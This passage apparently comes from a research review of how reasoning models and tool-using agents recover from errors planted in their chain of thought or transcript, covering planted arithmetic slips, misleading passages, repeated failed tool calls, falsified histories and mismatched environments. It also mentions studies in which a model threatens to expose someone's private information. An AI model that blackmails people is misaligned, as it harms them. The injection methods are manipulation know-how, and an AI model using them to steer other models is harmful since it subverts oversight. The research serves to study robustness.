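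The researchers also steered the models using their average activations in silently corrected replies minus those in ordinary replies. In a separate test with different sampling settings, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after a planted error from 77% to nearly 90%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to just over 50%. The difference in activations clearly affects recovery, but it comes from replies in which the model was already writing the right answer, so it may reflect recalculation rather than an earlier, silent detection of the error.

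### Useless and misleading passages

A wrong sum is a small fault, and the reasoning around it is still about the right question. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests much larger faults, inserted at the start of the reasoning block. The table adapts the paper's four types of fault to the kettle question.

| Type | Planted passage | Source |
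|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | "Let me think step by step. Yes, this should be the answer." | 15 passages written by hand |
| Irrelevant | Reasoning about photosynthesis | A model's reasoning on another question in the test |
| Misdirecting | Reasoning about four kettles instead of three | A model's reasoning on a slightly altered question |
| Incorrect | Reasoning about the right question that ends at $90 | Failed attempts by a small model with 1.5 billion parameters |

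They also cut the irrelevant and misdirecting passages to 10%, 33% and 66% of their length. In the main tests, they ran five R1-Distill models (7 to 70 billion parameters) on 2,064 questions from five maths, science and coding benchmarks. For incorrect passages, they used only the 1,240 questions that the small model had failed.

The researchers first tested whether models could recognise unhelpful passages. They showed a model the question and the passage, asked whether the passage was useful, and told it not to solve the question. Most models recognised uninformative, irrelevant and misdirecting passages well, and the larger models were almost perfect on irrelevant ones. But most were poor at recognising incorrect passages, and much worse at this than at solving the same questions from scratch.

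They then planted the same passages in the reasoning block. The models' average accuracy was above 70% without a planted passage, and every type of passage lowered it. Irrelevant, incorrect and full-length misdirecting passages lowered it most. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

Models can therefore recognise an irrelevant passage and still follow it, but the two tests differ in more than the task. In the recognition test, the passage was in the user's message and the model was told which kind of fault to look for. In the recovery test, the passage appeared to be the model's own, and the model was not asked about it.

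Larger models did worse than smaller ones after short irrelevant passages. When the passages were 10% of their full length, the smallest R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. The same tendency appeared in two other model families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, and in a safety test with harmful requests planted in the reasoning. With full-length irrelevant passages, size made little difference.

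Yang and colleagues read 30 successful and 30 failed responses from the 70-billion-parameter model after short irrelevant passages were planted in its reasoning. In 16 of the successes, the model identified during its reasoning that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only in its reply, and in five it was right by chance. In 28 of the failures, it continued in the manner of the planted passage. Twenty-nine of the failures contained apparent self-correction, but the model was checking its steps on the wrong question, so counting words such as "wait" would have overstated its recovery.

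A general instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −0.05 and +0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the planted passage raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 for incorrect and full-length misdirecting passages, and by 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. Accuracy after the first two types still reached at most about half its original level.

The gains may be larger partly because these passages already end with a final answer, so without the added words the model would probably stop reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because full-length irrelevant passages also end with an answer, and the gains there were much smaller.

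### Errors deeper in the reasoning

Models recover far better when the planted fault is short and follows some of their own reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models, using only questions that all of them could solve. They cut each model's correct reasoning at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or the opening of unrelated reasoning. They then had the model continue eight times and counted it as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

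Most models were close to perfect after most changes to their chain of thought. Early changes did more harm than late ones. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the weakest. In one example, a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9 was planted as a fact. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem.

Recovering from a wrong step took most of the models 9% to 32% more reasoning than the original run, and it took Phi-4-reasoning-plus almost five times as much.

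Accuracy fell most consistently when another model paraphrased the reasoning so far, even though this introduced no error. The paraphrase removed many expressions of doubt, and the tested models continued in the more confident style. Only 7.6% of sentences written after a paraphrase expressed doubt, compared with 15.3% in untouched reasoning. Most of the models also wrote much shorter chains. A planted mistake in unusually confident prose could therefore reduce recovery partly through its style, and inserting a harmless passage in the same style would show whether it does.

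Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, inserted longer distractions. They took the first fifth of a model's reasoning on one question and put it into the same model's reasoning on another, either at the start or after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the original reasoning. On questions that all 15 models had always solved, average accuracy fell from 100% to 74.9% in maths and to 59.1% in coding.

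A model's general ability did not reliably predict how often it recovered. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average on the maths benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered in only 33.4% of cases, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered in 98.4%.

Insertions at the start did the most harm. Models usually begin by restating the question, and when Li and Goyal kept that first paragraph before the insertion, average recovery rose above 83.5% for all but two models. The paragraph adds no information, but it apparently helps the model return to its task. This may also partly explain why models recovered poorly in Yang and colleagues' study and well in von Recum and colleagues', since Yang and colleagues' models had written nothing of their own before the planted passage.

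Recovery also depends on the kind of fault. In von Recum and colleagues' logic tasks, adding "Wait" after a wrong step improved robustness by less than one percentage point, because the models already recovered so often without it. Adding it after unrelated reasoning inserted 10% of the way through the chain of thought improved robustness by 20.5 points. Reasoning models seem to be better at checking a step than at detecting a change of subject.

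Training affects how well models recover. Li and Goyal trained small models on reasoning from either AM-Thinking-32B or models that recover better, using only solutions with correct answers. The small models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's reasoning still recovered less often than the others. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, then closed the gap. Li and Goyal suggest that the models learned to recover because reinforcement learning exposed them to reasoning that had gone wrong, but they did not test that explanation.

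Von Recum and colleagues intervened 30% of the way through one model's chain of thought, then had another model continue it. In this test, robustness depended much more on the model that continued the reasoning than on the one that started it. QwQ-32B was robust on 97% to 99% of problems, whichever of three models had written the beginning, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model was robust on only 65% to 67%.

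Good reasoning from a stronger model helped less than one might expect. Li and Goyal gave models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning on questions the weaker models could almost never solve. No model solved more than 9.2% of the maths questions shared by all the models in this test. Some of the passages already contained the right answer, but models sometimes rejected it and went on to reason incorrectly. So a model that abandons the reasoning it was given has not necessarily found a mistake in it.

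### Edited and resampled sentences

Almost all of these passages are off-policy, meaning that the model didn't write them, and a model may ignore an inserted sentence that it would have acted on if the sentence were its own. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) directly compared inserted sentences with the model's own, using scenarios in which a model has private information about someone and may threaten to expose it. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage the threat, such as an expression of doubt or an ethical objection.

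The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different run. For the on-policy version, the researchers cut the reasoning at the same kind of point, sampled many next sentences from the model, and kept those with the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences mostly had almost no effect on the final decision. The resampled ones had much larger effects, and some eliminated the threats.

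Resampled sentences and off-policy edits differed less in their immediate effects. In the blackmail scenario, 11% of resampled sentences had no visible effect on the surrounding text, compared with 25% to 28% of off-policy edits. Nearby changes to the model's plan followed 67% of resampled sentences and 62% to 65% of off-policy edits. Many off-policy edits therefore affected the next few sentences before the model returned to its earlier course.

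A handwritten mistake may therefore produce too high a score on a test of recovery. The model may drop the planted step because it does not fit, which looks like correction. Whether models can also tell that someone has edited their reasoning is a separate question. The size of the effect may differ between arithmetic, where a model can recalculate a false value, and a decision about a threat, where it has no such check.

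Macar and colleagues also moved a model's own reasoning from one prompt to another. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from each question and prefilled the reasoning block with the first sentences of the chain. The more sentences they included, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, and the increase was usually gradual. A slight bias spread over many plausible sentences may be harder for a model to correct than one false number.

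### Reasoning that leads to a tool call

Suppose the refund agent's reasoning contains the planted "3 × 38 = 104". In a reply to the customer, the agent can work through the sum again and arrive at $100. A call to the refund tool has only a field for the amount, so an agent that goes straight from its reasoning to the call has no space to recalculate. The high rate of silent recovery in Phan and colleagues' maths tests may therefore not apply to tool calls.

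Editing a model's reasoning can change its actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested this on a robot-control model that reasons in words before it acts. When the researchers corrupted the instruction and let the model reason from it, the success rate fell by 85.8 points to 11.5%. When they kept the corrupted instruction but inserted the correct reasoning, the success rate rose to 59.3%, recovering more than half of the loss.

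Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of intervention to help tool-using agents. In their method, ReIn (Reasoning Inception), a separate language model checks the conversation for known kinds of problems, such as an ambiguous request or one that the service cannot handle. If it finds one, it writes a recovery plan and inserts it as a "think" step before the agent's next action. The plan might tell the agent to file an internal error report or transfer the customer to a human. The agent's weights and system prompt stay the same.

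ReIn was tested on 588 airline and retail cases adapted from τ-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. It substantially improved task success and did better than changes to the prompt. So agents do act on reasoning they didn't write, at least when it is sensible and suits the situation. The result doesn't show whether agents would reject a false plan, and the original errors came from the user, not the agent.

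None of these experiments measures how often an agent corrects false reasoning before it calls a tool. To test this directly, an experimenter would put a wrong order number or amount in an open reasoning block and score the arguments of the agent's first call. If the call is wrong, the experimenter would let the tool run and score separately whether the agent notices the result and reverses the action. The experimenter would also run the same checks with the original reasoning, to catch false alarms.

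## Why do models repeat or extend a mistake already in the transcript?

A model may repeat a mistake because it copies its text from the transcript, or make new mistakes because it imitates an author who has made many or builds on a wrong value. Suppose the refund agent has refunded order 4471 instead of 4417. If it copies, it refunds 4471 again. If it imitates a careless author, it makes an unrelated mistake, such as skipping the next customer's identity check. If it builds on the wrong value, it sends the customer a receipt for order 4471. The best evidence for copying comes from very small models, and the evidence for imitation comes mostly from a simple adding task.

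### One failed call

When a tool call fails, an agent's software normally adds the call and its error message to the transcript, on the assumption that the model will then avoid that call. Gumaan tested this assumption on six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, using the rule-written failing calls and programs described earlier. He tested all six on simulated tool calls and three of them also on repairing short Python programs.

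He measured what he calls the corrective gain:

$$G = \ln \pi(a^{\times} \mid C) - \ln \pi(a^{\times} \mid C \oplus (a^{\times}, o^{\times}))$$

Here $\pi(a^{\times} \mid C)$ is the probability that the model writes the failed call $a^{\times}$ after the transcript $C$. The second term uses the same probability after the software adds the call and its error message $o^{\times}$. The gain is positive if the record of the failure makes a repeat less likely, as intended, and negative if it makes a repeat more likely. For example, if the refund agent gives the call `issue_refunds` a probability of 1% before it fails and 10% afterwards, the gain is ln 0.01 − ln 0.10, or about −2.3 nats (the unit of natural logarithms).

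The gain was negative for all six models, and for at least 90% of each model's tool calls. It averaged −17.4 nats, or −1.03 nats per token, so each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as probable on average. The gain per token was also close to −1 nat in program repair, although the error messages there came from the Python interpreter instead of Gumaan.

He also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. On average, the failed call's share of the four calls' total probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly on 19% of items after the failure and on none before it. The table gives each model's results on tool calls. Its last two columns split the rise in log-probability into two parts, explained below.

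| Model | Share before | Share after | Exact repeats after | Copying (nats) | Meaning (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% | 21.7 | 2.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% | 16.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% | 18.3 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% | 9.4 | 3.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% | 11.7 | 2.2 |

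Nearly all the exact repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models, so the 19% average is a poor guide to the other families. Qwen3-0.6B had one of the largest increases but no exact repeats, because it gave the failed calls such a low probability to begin with.

The correct call's log-probability also rose after the failure, by 4.3 nats on average, because it shares most of its text with the failed call. But the failed call's log-probability rose about four times as much, so the mistake became more likely relative to the correct call.

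### Copying the call or misreading the error

A model might repeat a failed call because it does not understand the error message, or because the call is now in the transcript for it to copy. To separate these, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral tool result, $o^{\varnothing}$, that only acknowledges the call ("Call recorded."). This gives two differences:

$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} = \ln \pi(a^{\times} \mid C \oplus (a^{\times}, o^{\varnothing})) - \ln \pi(a^{\times} \mid C)$$

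$$\Delta_{\text{sem}} = \ln \pi(a^{\times} \mid C \oplus (a^{\times}, o^{\times})) - \ln \pi(a^{\times} \mid C \oplus (a^{\times}, o^{\varnothing}))$$

The first measures the effect of having the call in the transcript, and the second measures the additional effect of the error message. They sum to $-G$. If the models used the error message well, $\Delta_{\text{sem}}$ would be large and negative.

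Copying accounted for 83% of the effect on tool calls. The error message made the models slightly more likely to repeat the mistake, perhaps because it includes the tool's name and the argument again. In program repair, the interpreter's message made the models less likely to repeat the faulty program, but this effect was far too weak to offset the copying.

The models were also about as likely to repeat the call after an error message as after a message reporting success. The average difference was 0.8 nats, with repeats more likely after an error. Shortening the error message or adding a hint about the right argument had no clear effect. Having the same call fail twice instead of once raised the log-probability of another repeat by 3.3 nats.

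These results count against the idea that a clearer error message would stop a small model from repeating itself. But they cover only calls that the software rejects. Gumaan did not test a mistaken call that the software accepts, like the refund of order 4471, where the tool result contains no error message.

### Deleting or describing the failed attempt

If the text of the failed call causes the harm, removing it should help. Gumaan had the software replace the call and its error message with a short note giving the tool's name and the type of error. This removed 76% of the effect on tool calls and reduced exact repeats to 0% in five models and 2% in the sixth. In program repair the gain became positive, so the note helped, as the full record should have. In the two models he tested further, a note saying only that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing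 the text, not from naming the tool and error.

He then let Qwen2.5-0.5B run freely on 24 tasks, for up to six steps each, always choosing the most likely next token. The table compares six ways of handling the model's own mistakes.

| What happens after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call and error message stay | 42% | 31% | 29% |
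| They stay, and the system prompt forbids repeating failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| A description replaces them | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| The software deletes them | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| They stay, and the software blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| A description replaces them, and the software blocks exact repeats | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed attempt produced by far the most repetition, even though it is a standard recommendation. Deletion returns the transcript to $C$, from which the model wrote the failed call, so a model that always picks the most likely token will write that call again. Some randomness could break the loop, so the result applies mainly to agents that run with little or no randomness.

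The same remedy would have appeared to work very well in a test with planted mistakes. None of the six models would have written Gumaan's planted calls from $C$, so deleting them would have prevented every exact repeat. In the free runs, the model had made the mistake from $C$ by itself, and it made it again after the deletion. A test of a remedy for repetition therefore needs mistakes that the model makes on its own.

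Less repetition did not lead to more success. The description reduced repeats, though with 24 tasks the reduction could be due to chance, and the agent solved two fewer tasks. One passage of the paper states that success rose, but the results table contradicts it. Blocking exact repeats clearly reduced them and left success unchanged. In one task, the agent wrote the same faulty file-writing call five times. With the block, it wrote the same call but added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The instruction not to repeat failed calls raised success from 42% to 58% without a clear effect on repetition, and Gumaan does not claim to know why.

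The data do not support extending these results to larger agents. The effect shrank with size within the SmolLM2 family, from 23.9 nats at 135 million parameters to 13.9 at 1.7 billion. A trend line through all six models would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters. When Gumaan left out one model at a time, that point ranged from 20 to 79 billion, so he rejects it as a prediction. Frontier models might copy failed calls less, make better use of error messages, or do neither.

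### Many mistakes in the history

A single failed call gives the model one mistake to copy, but a long history of many different mistakes may also change how accurately it works. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They tested it with the task described earlier, in which a model looks up one word per turn and adds its number, between −99 and 99, to a running total. Most of the models got the first turn almost always right, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they compared, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

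Their scoring rule counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total is wrong, so carrying an earlier error forward does not lower the score. If the true total is 120, the history gives 130, and the next word is worth −15, then 115 counts as correct. A model that worked out the true total, 105, would count as wrong, but this probably matters little for models that have to answer directly. Without reasoning, even the largest models tested could not reliably add more than about six numbers in one turn, so they could hardly have re-added a hundred.

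The researchers rewrote the earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, but this effect of length shrank as model size increased. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors.

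Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, and a higher share of errors lowered it more. This effect persisted even in the three largest models. The comparison is strong evidence that errors in the history cause new errors in this task.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that models repeat mistakes for the same reason they learn from examples in a prompt. A model that predicts the most likely continuation of a transcript will pick up a pattern of frequent mistakes just as it picks up a pattern of correct examples.

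They tried two remedies. Asking the model to recheck its earlier total in every turn helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context windows. Keeping only the most recent turns helped Gemma3-12B, and keeping fewer turns helped more. This suits tasks where the model needs only the last total, but a refund agent would lose the customer's request. Keeping fewer turns also shortens the transcript, so the gain may not come only from removing errors.

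The researchers also read annotated records of failed agent runs and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. This is weak evidence, because they looked for runs where the agent kept making mistakes, which can also happen when a task is difficult. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) adds that the controlled evidence comes from rewritten histories without an environment, where a mistake such as a wrong total exists only in the transcript. When an agent acts in an environment, a mistake such as a wrong refund also changes an account.

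### Does reasoning protect the model?

With thinking mode on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 regardless of what share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues removed the reasoning from all earlier turns, so the transcript contained the planted answers but no reasoning that led to them, and the model reasoned afresh about the current turn.

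They offer two possible explanations: reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern, or the missing reasoning may have weakened the influence of earlier turns. They also report that the models' reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. That is hard to reconcile with the scoring rule, because a model that ignored the earlier totals would have to add up every word again. It would then reach the true total, which the rule counts as wrong when the previous total was wrong.

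Reasoning gave no such protection when the history contained flawed reasoning. Sinha and colleagues asked Gemma3 models to think step by step, but the models stopped after a few turns unless the history also contained step-by-step reasoning. The researchers therefore generated reasoning with errors for the earlier turns, and accuracy again fell as the share of errors rose. The Gemma3 and Qwen3 tests differ in the models, their training and the contents of the history, so we can't tell which of these caused the different results. A direct test would give one thinking model the same wrong answers twice, once with flawed reasoning blocks in the earlier turns and once without.

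Many current agents keep their earlier reasoning. Newer Claude models do so by default, so a result obtained with the reasoning removed may not apply to them.

### Newer and larger models

The closest thing to a replication on a 2026 model tested answers to questions rather than tool calls. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in finished assistant turns, then asked the same question again without giving feedback on the earlier answers. They tested one 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each problem, they planted the model's own most common wrong answer, or a random number if the model never got that problem wrong.

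On 43 problems about shapes, the planted answers lowered accuracy by an average of 37%. On coding problems that the models had failed on their first attempt, five turns of faulty code lowered the success rate by an average of 36%. All three models lost accuracy on the shape problems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could reason before answering. So the protection that Sinha and colleagues found in thinking models is not general. Their task required a new total in each turn, whereas a model can reuse an old answer when a question is repeated.

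Accuracy fell further when more wrong answers were planted. In three open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, one wrong answer lowered average accuracy across six tests by 10% to 42%, depending on the model, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%. The models' own mistakes also tended to match the planted ones. On science questions with four options, Nam and colleagues repeated one randomly chosen wrong option in earlier assistant turns. That option made up 45% to 87% of seven open models' wrong answers after two such turns, and 75% to 99% after ten. A model choosing randomly among the three wrong options would pick it about 33% of the time.

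Correct answers in the transcript influenced models in a similar way. For five programming problems, Nam and colleagues put a correct but unusual solution in the earlier turns and sampled 50 new solutions per problem. On three of the problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced only one distinct solution across all 50 samples, compared with 13, 3 and 27 without the example. This suggests that the models were reusing what was in the transcript, whether or not it was wrong.

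Nam and colleagues found that a wrong answer from the user lowered accuracy on the shape problems by 39%, about as much as one from the assistant. Tsui found a large gap between the two roles, but in his test the model continued directly from its own error. Nam and colleagues always started a new assistant turn, which may be why their gap is so small.

For agents, the evidence on newer models is less direct. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao et al., 2026) compared agents that kept their whole history with agents whose history was trimmed to the latest round whenever it reached 12 rounds. With trimming, average scores across eight environments rose from 54.4 to 68.9 for Qwen3-8B with thinking off, from 48.3 to 59.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 64.6 to 71.1 for GPT-4o-mini.

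Wan and colleagues attribute the gain from clearing the history to a reduction in imitation. When a model writes a token, it gives different weights to the earlier tokens, a process called attention. The researchers found that the models gave unusual weight to tokens at about the same position in their own earlier replies, as if following a template, and that clearing the history reduced this. But the attention pattern is only a correlation, and clearing the history also removes tool results and shortens the transcript. Since the researchers did not vary the number of errors, the agents may have been imitating their earlier turns in general rather than their mistakes in particular.

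Clearing all but the latest round of the history helped Wan and colleagues' agents, while deleting failed calls made Gumaan's agent repeat itself more. These results are compatible because Wan and colleagues kept that round and sampled tokens with some randomness, so their agents did not return to the exact transcript that had led to a mistake and make the same choice again.

### Telling the explanations apart

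Gumaan's best evidence that models copy a mistake, rather than become more careless in general, comes from a version in which the call that failed was a different wrong call from the one he scored. If a failure only made the model more error-prone, any failed call should raise the probability of the scored call. In the two models he tested, the effect was roughly 19 nats when the scored call itself had failed, and 13.7 nats smaller when the other call had failed. The remaining effect may still be copying, because both wrong calls were altered versions of the same correct call and shared most of their text.

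Copying is a poor explanation for the running-sum results, because the models did better with an error-free history, which contains just as many old totals to copy. The scoring rule also excludes errors that the model merely carries forward. The remaining explanation is imitation. The model may have inferred that the author was careless, or it may only have assigned a lower probability to the rule that each total equals the last one plus the new number, since many of the planted totals broke that rule. Presenting the same wrong totals as another person's work would help distinguish these possibilities.

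A counting experiment isolates the effect of a wrong value. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a long series of records to process and number. With its history unaltered, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one number in the history, at about step 100, so that it was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. It wrote a new number each time, so it was not copying an old answer, and it kept adding one correctly, so its counting had not degraded.

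The task told the model to continue the count, which may be why it relied on the previous number. When an exact reminder of the last valid count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps, so the model could use correct information when it was provided.

A single reminder was less reliable. In a second experiment, Serval put irrelevant text before every message, which caused counting errors in most runs, and gave one reminder after the first error. Of the 15 runs with an error, 8 returned to the right count for at least five steps, but 4 of those later went wrong again. In 5 others, the count was never right again. The sample is small, but one correction may not be enough to overcome a history of wrong values.

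In the refund example, an experimenter could look for all three effects by having the customer ask for a receipt and then for a refund on a second order. A receipt for order 4471 would mean the agent had carried the wrong value forward, and another refund of order 4471 would point to copying. Other mistakes on the second order would suggest imitation if they were more common than after a transcript without the planted mistake.

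## Does the environment have to match the planted history?

The environment has to match the history if an experiment is meant to test whether an agent repairs the effects of a wrong action. When the transcript shows an effect that never happened, the agent has nothing to repair, and its score depends partly on whether it believes the transcript or checks it against the environment.

### Three ways to finish a wrong call

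After writing the call that refunds order 4471, the experimenter has to supply a result for it. They can execute the call in a copy of the shop's system and paste the real result into the transcript. They can also skip execution and either invent a result or state in the result that the environment was not changed.

| Choice | Result in the transcript | What the agent finds if it checks | Repair needed |
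|---|---|---|---|
| Execute the call | "$112 refunded on order 4471" | $112 refunded on 4471, nothing on 4417 | Reverse the refund on 4471, then refund 4417 |
| Invent a result | "$112 refunded on order 4471" | No refund on either order | Refund 4417 |
| Leave the environment untouched | "Refund failed, no money moved" | No refund on either order | Refund 4417 |

The transcript is accurate if the experimenter executes the planted call or reports that it had no effect. Gumaan's rejected tool calls are an example of the second approach.

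An invented result makes the agent's behaviour hard to score. Suppose one agent never notices the wrong order number, later refunds order 4417 because the customer complains, and leaves 4471 alone. The final balances are correct, so a test that checks only balances counts this as a recovery. A more attentive agent notices the mistake and tries to reverse the $112 refund. That refund never happened, so the tool may return an error, or a badly designed tool may charge the other customer $112. The attentive agent then scores worse because it trusted its own transcript.

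An agent that checks the orders before acting would avoid this, but it would also find out that its transcript is false. Its next step then depends on how it handles unreliable records, which is a different ability from correcting its own mistakes.

None of this matters when the mistake exists only as text, as in Sinha and colleagues' adding task.

### Executing the planted call

To execute a wrong call in the middle of a recorded run, the experimenter starts a fresh copy of the environment and repeats the recorded actions up to that point. They then execute the wrong call, copy its result into the transcript, and have the model continue from that transcript in the same environment.

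In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) shows that coding agents' environments can be rebuilt very reliably. When she reran 11,702 recorded commands in fresh containers (isolated copies of a computer system), the return codes, which indicate success or failure, matched the recorded ones 99.99% of the time. Other environments may be harder to rebuild, and Dokme and colleagues warn that a replay can diverge when a command depends on the network.

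After the handover, every tool result has to come from the live environment, because results from the original recording soon stop matching the new run. When Gonuguntla had a different model take over 30% of the way through a run, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74% to 77% of cases. Only 3% to 8% of the recorded steps after that point still described a situation the new run had reached.

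Even the original model often departed from its own recording. With randomness switched off, its first action after the handover differed from the recorded one in 35% of cases for a small Qwen model and 6% for a larger one. Gonuguntla attributes much of this to the way the software served the small model. A simulated customer also has to respond to what the agent does in the new run, so Dokme and colleagues never reuse recorded replies.

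### A false result may not prompt a check

An agent has little reason to check an invented result that looks plausible, so it may not soon discover that the result is false. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, changed the result of one order lookup in simulated retail conversations and left the database as it was. The lookup call was correct, so this was a fault in the environment rather than a planted mistake, but it still left the agent with a transcript that its database contradicted.

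In one version, an error message replaced the order details. In another, the details were intact except for a false order status, such as one that changes whether the shop allows a return. Xu and colleagues then calculated how likely Qwen3-8B was to call each of its 16 tools or reply to the customer next.

The error message made the model more likely to look up the current state again in 34 of 53 tasks and less likely in 2. The false status had no consistent effect, making another lookup more likely in 17 tasks and less likely in 14.

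The researchers also tracked the model's most likely action at each later step. The false status changed that action 15 times, nine times to one that alters data and never to a tool that would have rechecked the order. After the error message, it changed 28 times, 16 of them to a tool that rereads the state. This evidence comes from one small model, and the researchers forced it along a fixed series of actions, so the figures show its most likely action at each step, not how complete runs would end.

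### Different histories over the same environment

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* tested mismatches in complete runs. The first of its two main experiments used AgentCE-Bench, a set of planning tasks in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. The agent looks up the options and commits one to each empty square.

The researchers took 319 states in which an agent running Gemini 3.7 Flash or GPT-5.6 Luna had committed a wrong value through a natural error. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from four versions of each transcript, with the wrong value still in the environment every time. To measure recovery, the researchers took the next two or three squares that needed a correct value and calculated the share that had one at the end. In 272 of the 319 states, these squares included the one with the known mistake.

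| Version | What the transcript contains | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| O | The original history | 50.1% |
| F | The wrong call and its result, rewritten as if the agent had committed the correct value | 43.7% |
| N | The original history, then a user message with no information | 50.6% |
| T | The original history, then a user message that identifies the mistake and gives the correct value | 65.8% |

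The messages in N and T had the same length, and padding made O and F equally long. In the refund example, F would show a refund on order 4417 while the shop's system still had the $112 refund on 4471.

The main measure compares each edit with its own control and then subtracts one effect from the other:

$$D = (T - N) - (F - O) = (65.8 - 50.6) - (43.7 - 50.1) = 15.2 + 6.4 = 21.6$$

The truthful message raised recovery by 15.2 points, and the falsified action lowered it by 6.4. The gap between the two effects was 21.6 points (95% interval 18.2 to 25.1). This gap was 24.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 19.2 for Claude Sonnet 5.

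Copying can't explain the harm from the falsified action. A model that copies values from its own earlier calls should do better with F, where the correct value is available to copy. The models may instead have treated the square as finished and moved on. But that would mainly cause losses at the falsified square, and 4.1 of the 6.4 points were lost at the other squares. The researchers have no explanation for those losses.

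Truth may not be the only reason the models did better with T. The message in T came from the user at the end of the transcript and made clear that work remained, while the edit in F was in the agent's own earlier call and hid the wrong value. Models often correct a user's error more readily than their own, so the message's role alone might favour T. To separate the effects of truth and placement, the researchers would need to test a false user message and a truthful edit to the agent's own call, and they tested neither.

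T also gives the model the answer. In a separate set of runs, a message that identified the wrong action without giving a replacement value improved recovery by only 1.6 points over a neutral message, which could be chance. A message with only the correct value improved recovery by 11.7 points over the original history. The gain from T is therefore mostly evidence that models can use a correction they are given rather than find one themselves.

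Models reached the 24-step limit in 60% of runs with T and 80% of runs with F, so some of the runs with F might have recovered with more steps. The limit is unlikely to explain the whole gap, which was already 26.2 points after six steps, when more than 92% of the runs in each version were still going.

The researchers also tried correcting the environment, again in separate runs from the same states. Rewriting the history lowered recovery by 5.5 points when the environment still held the error, and by 1.6 points, which is not clearly different from zero, when the environment was corrected too. This suggests that the mismatch between history and environment caused part of the loss, but the 3.9-point difference is small and was clear only for Claude Sonnet 5.

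### The same history over different environments

The second experiment varied the environment directly. The researchers ran GPT-5.5 on AppWorld tasks, froze each run after the agent first successfully changed an app's data, such as by creating an email draft, and kept 65 tasks. The change was part of the agent's ordinary work and not a selected mistake, so the experiment measures the effect of a mismatch between the history and the environment but not recovery from a planted error.

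At each frozen point, the transcript contained either the app's real confirmation or a message that the operation had failed and no data had changed. Independently of the message, the researchers restored the database to its state before or after the change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued twice from each of the four combinations of message and database state, for 1,040 runs in total. The table shows how often they completed the task.

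| Result in the transcript | Change absent from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.46% | 48.85% |
| Failure | 45.38% | 38.46% |

The two combinations in which transcript and database agree have the highest success rates, about 45% and 49%. The interaction measures how much the effect of a success message depends on the database:

$$I = (48.85 - 38.46) - (28.46 - 45.38) = 10.39 + 16.92 = 27.31$$

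Compared with a failure message, a success message raised the completion rate by about 10 points when it was true and lowered it by about 17 when it was false. Part of this effect may come from the wording, because only the failure message stated outright whether any data had changed.

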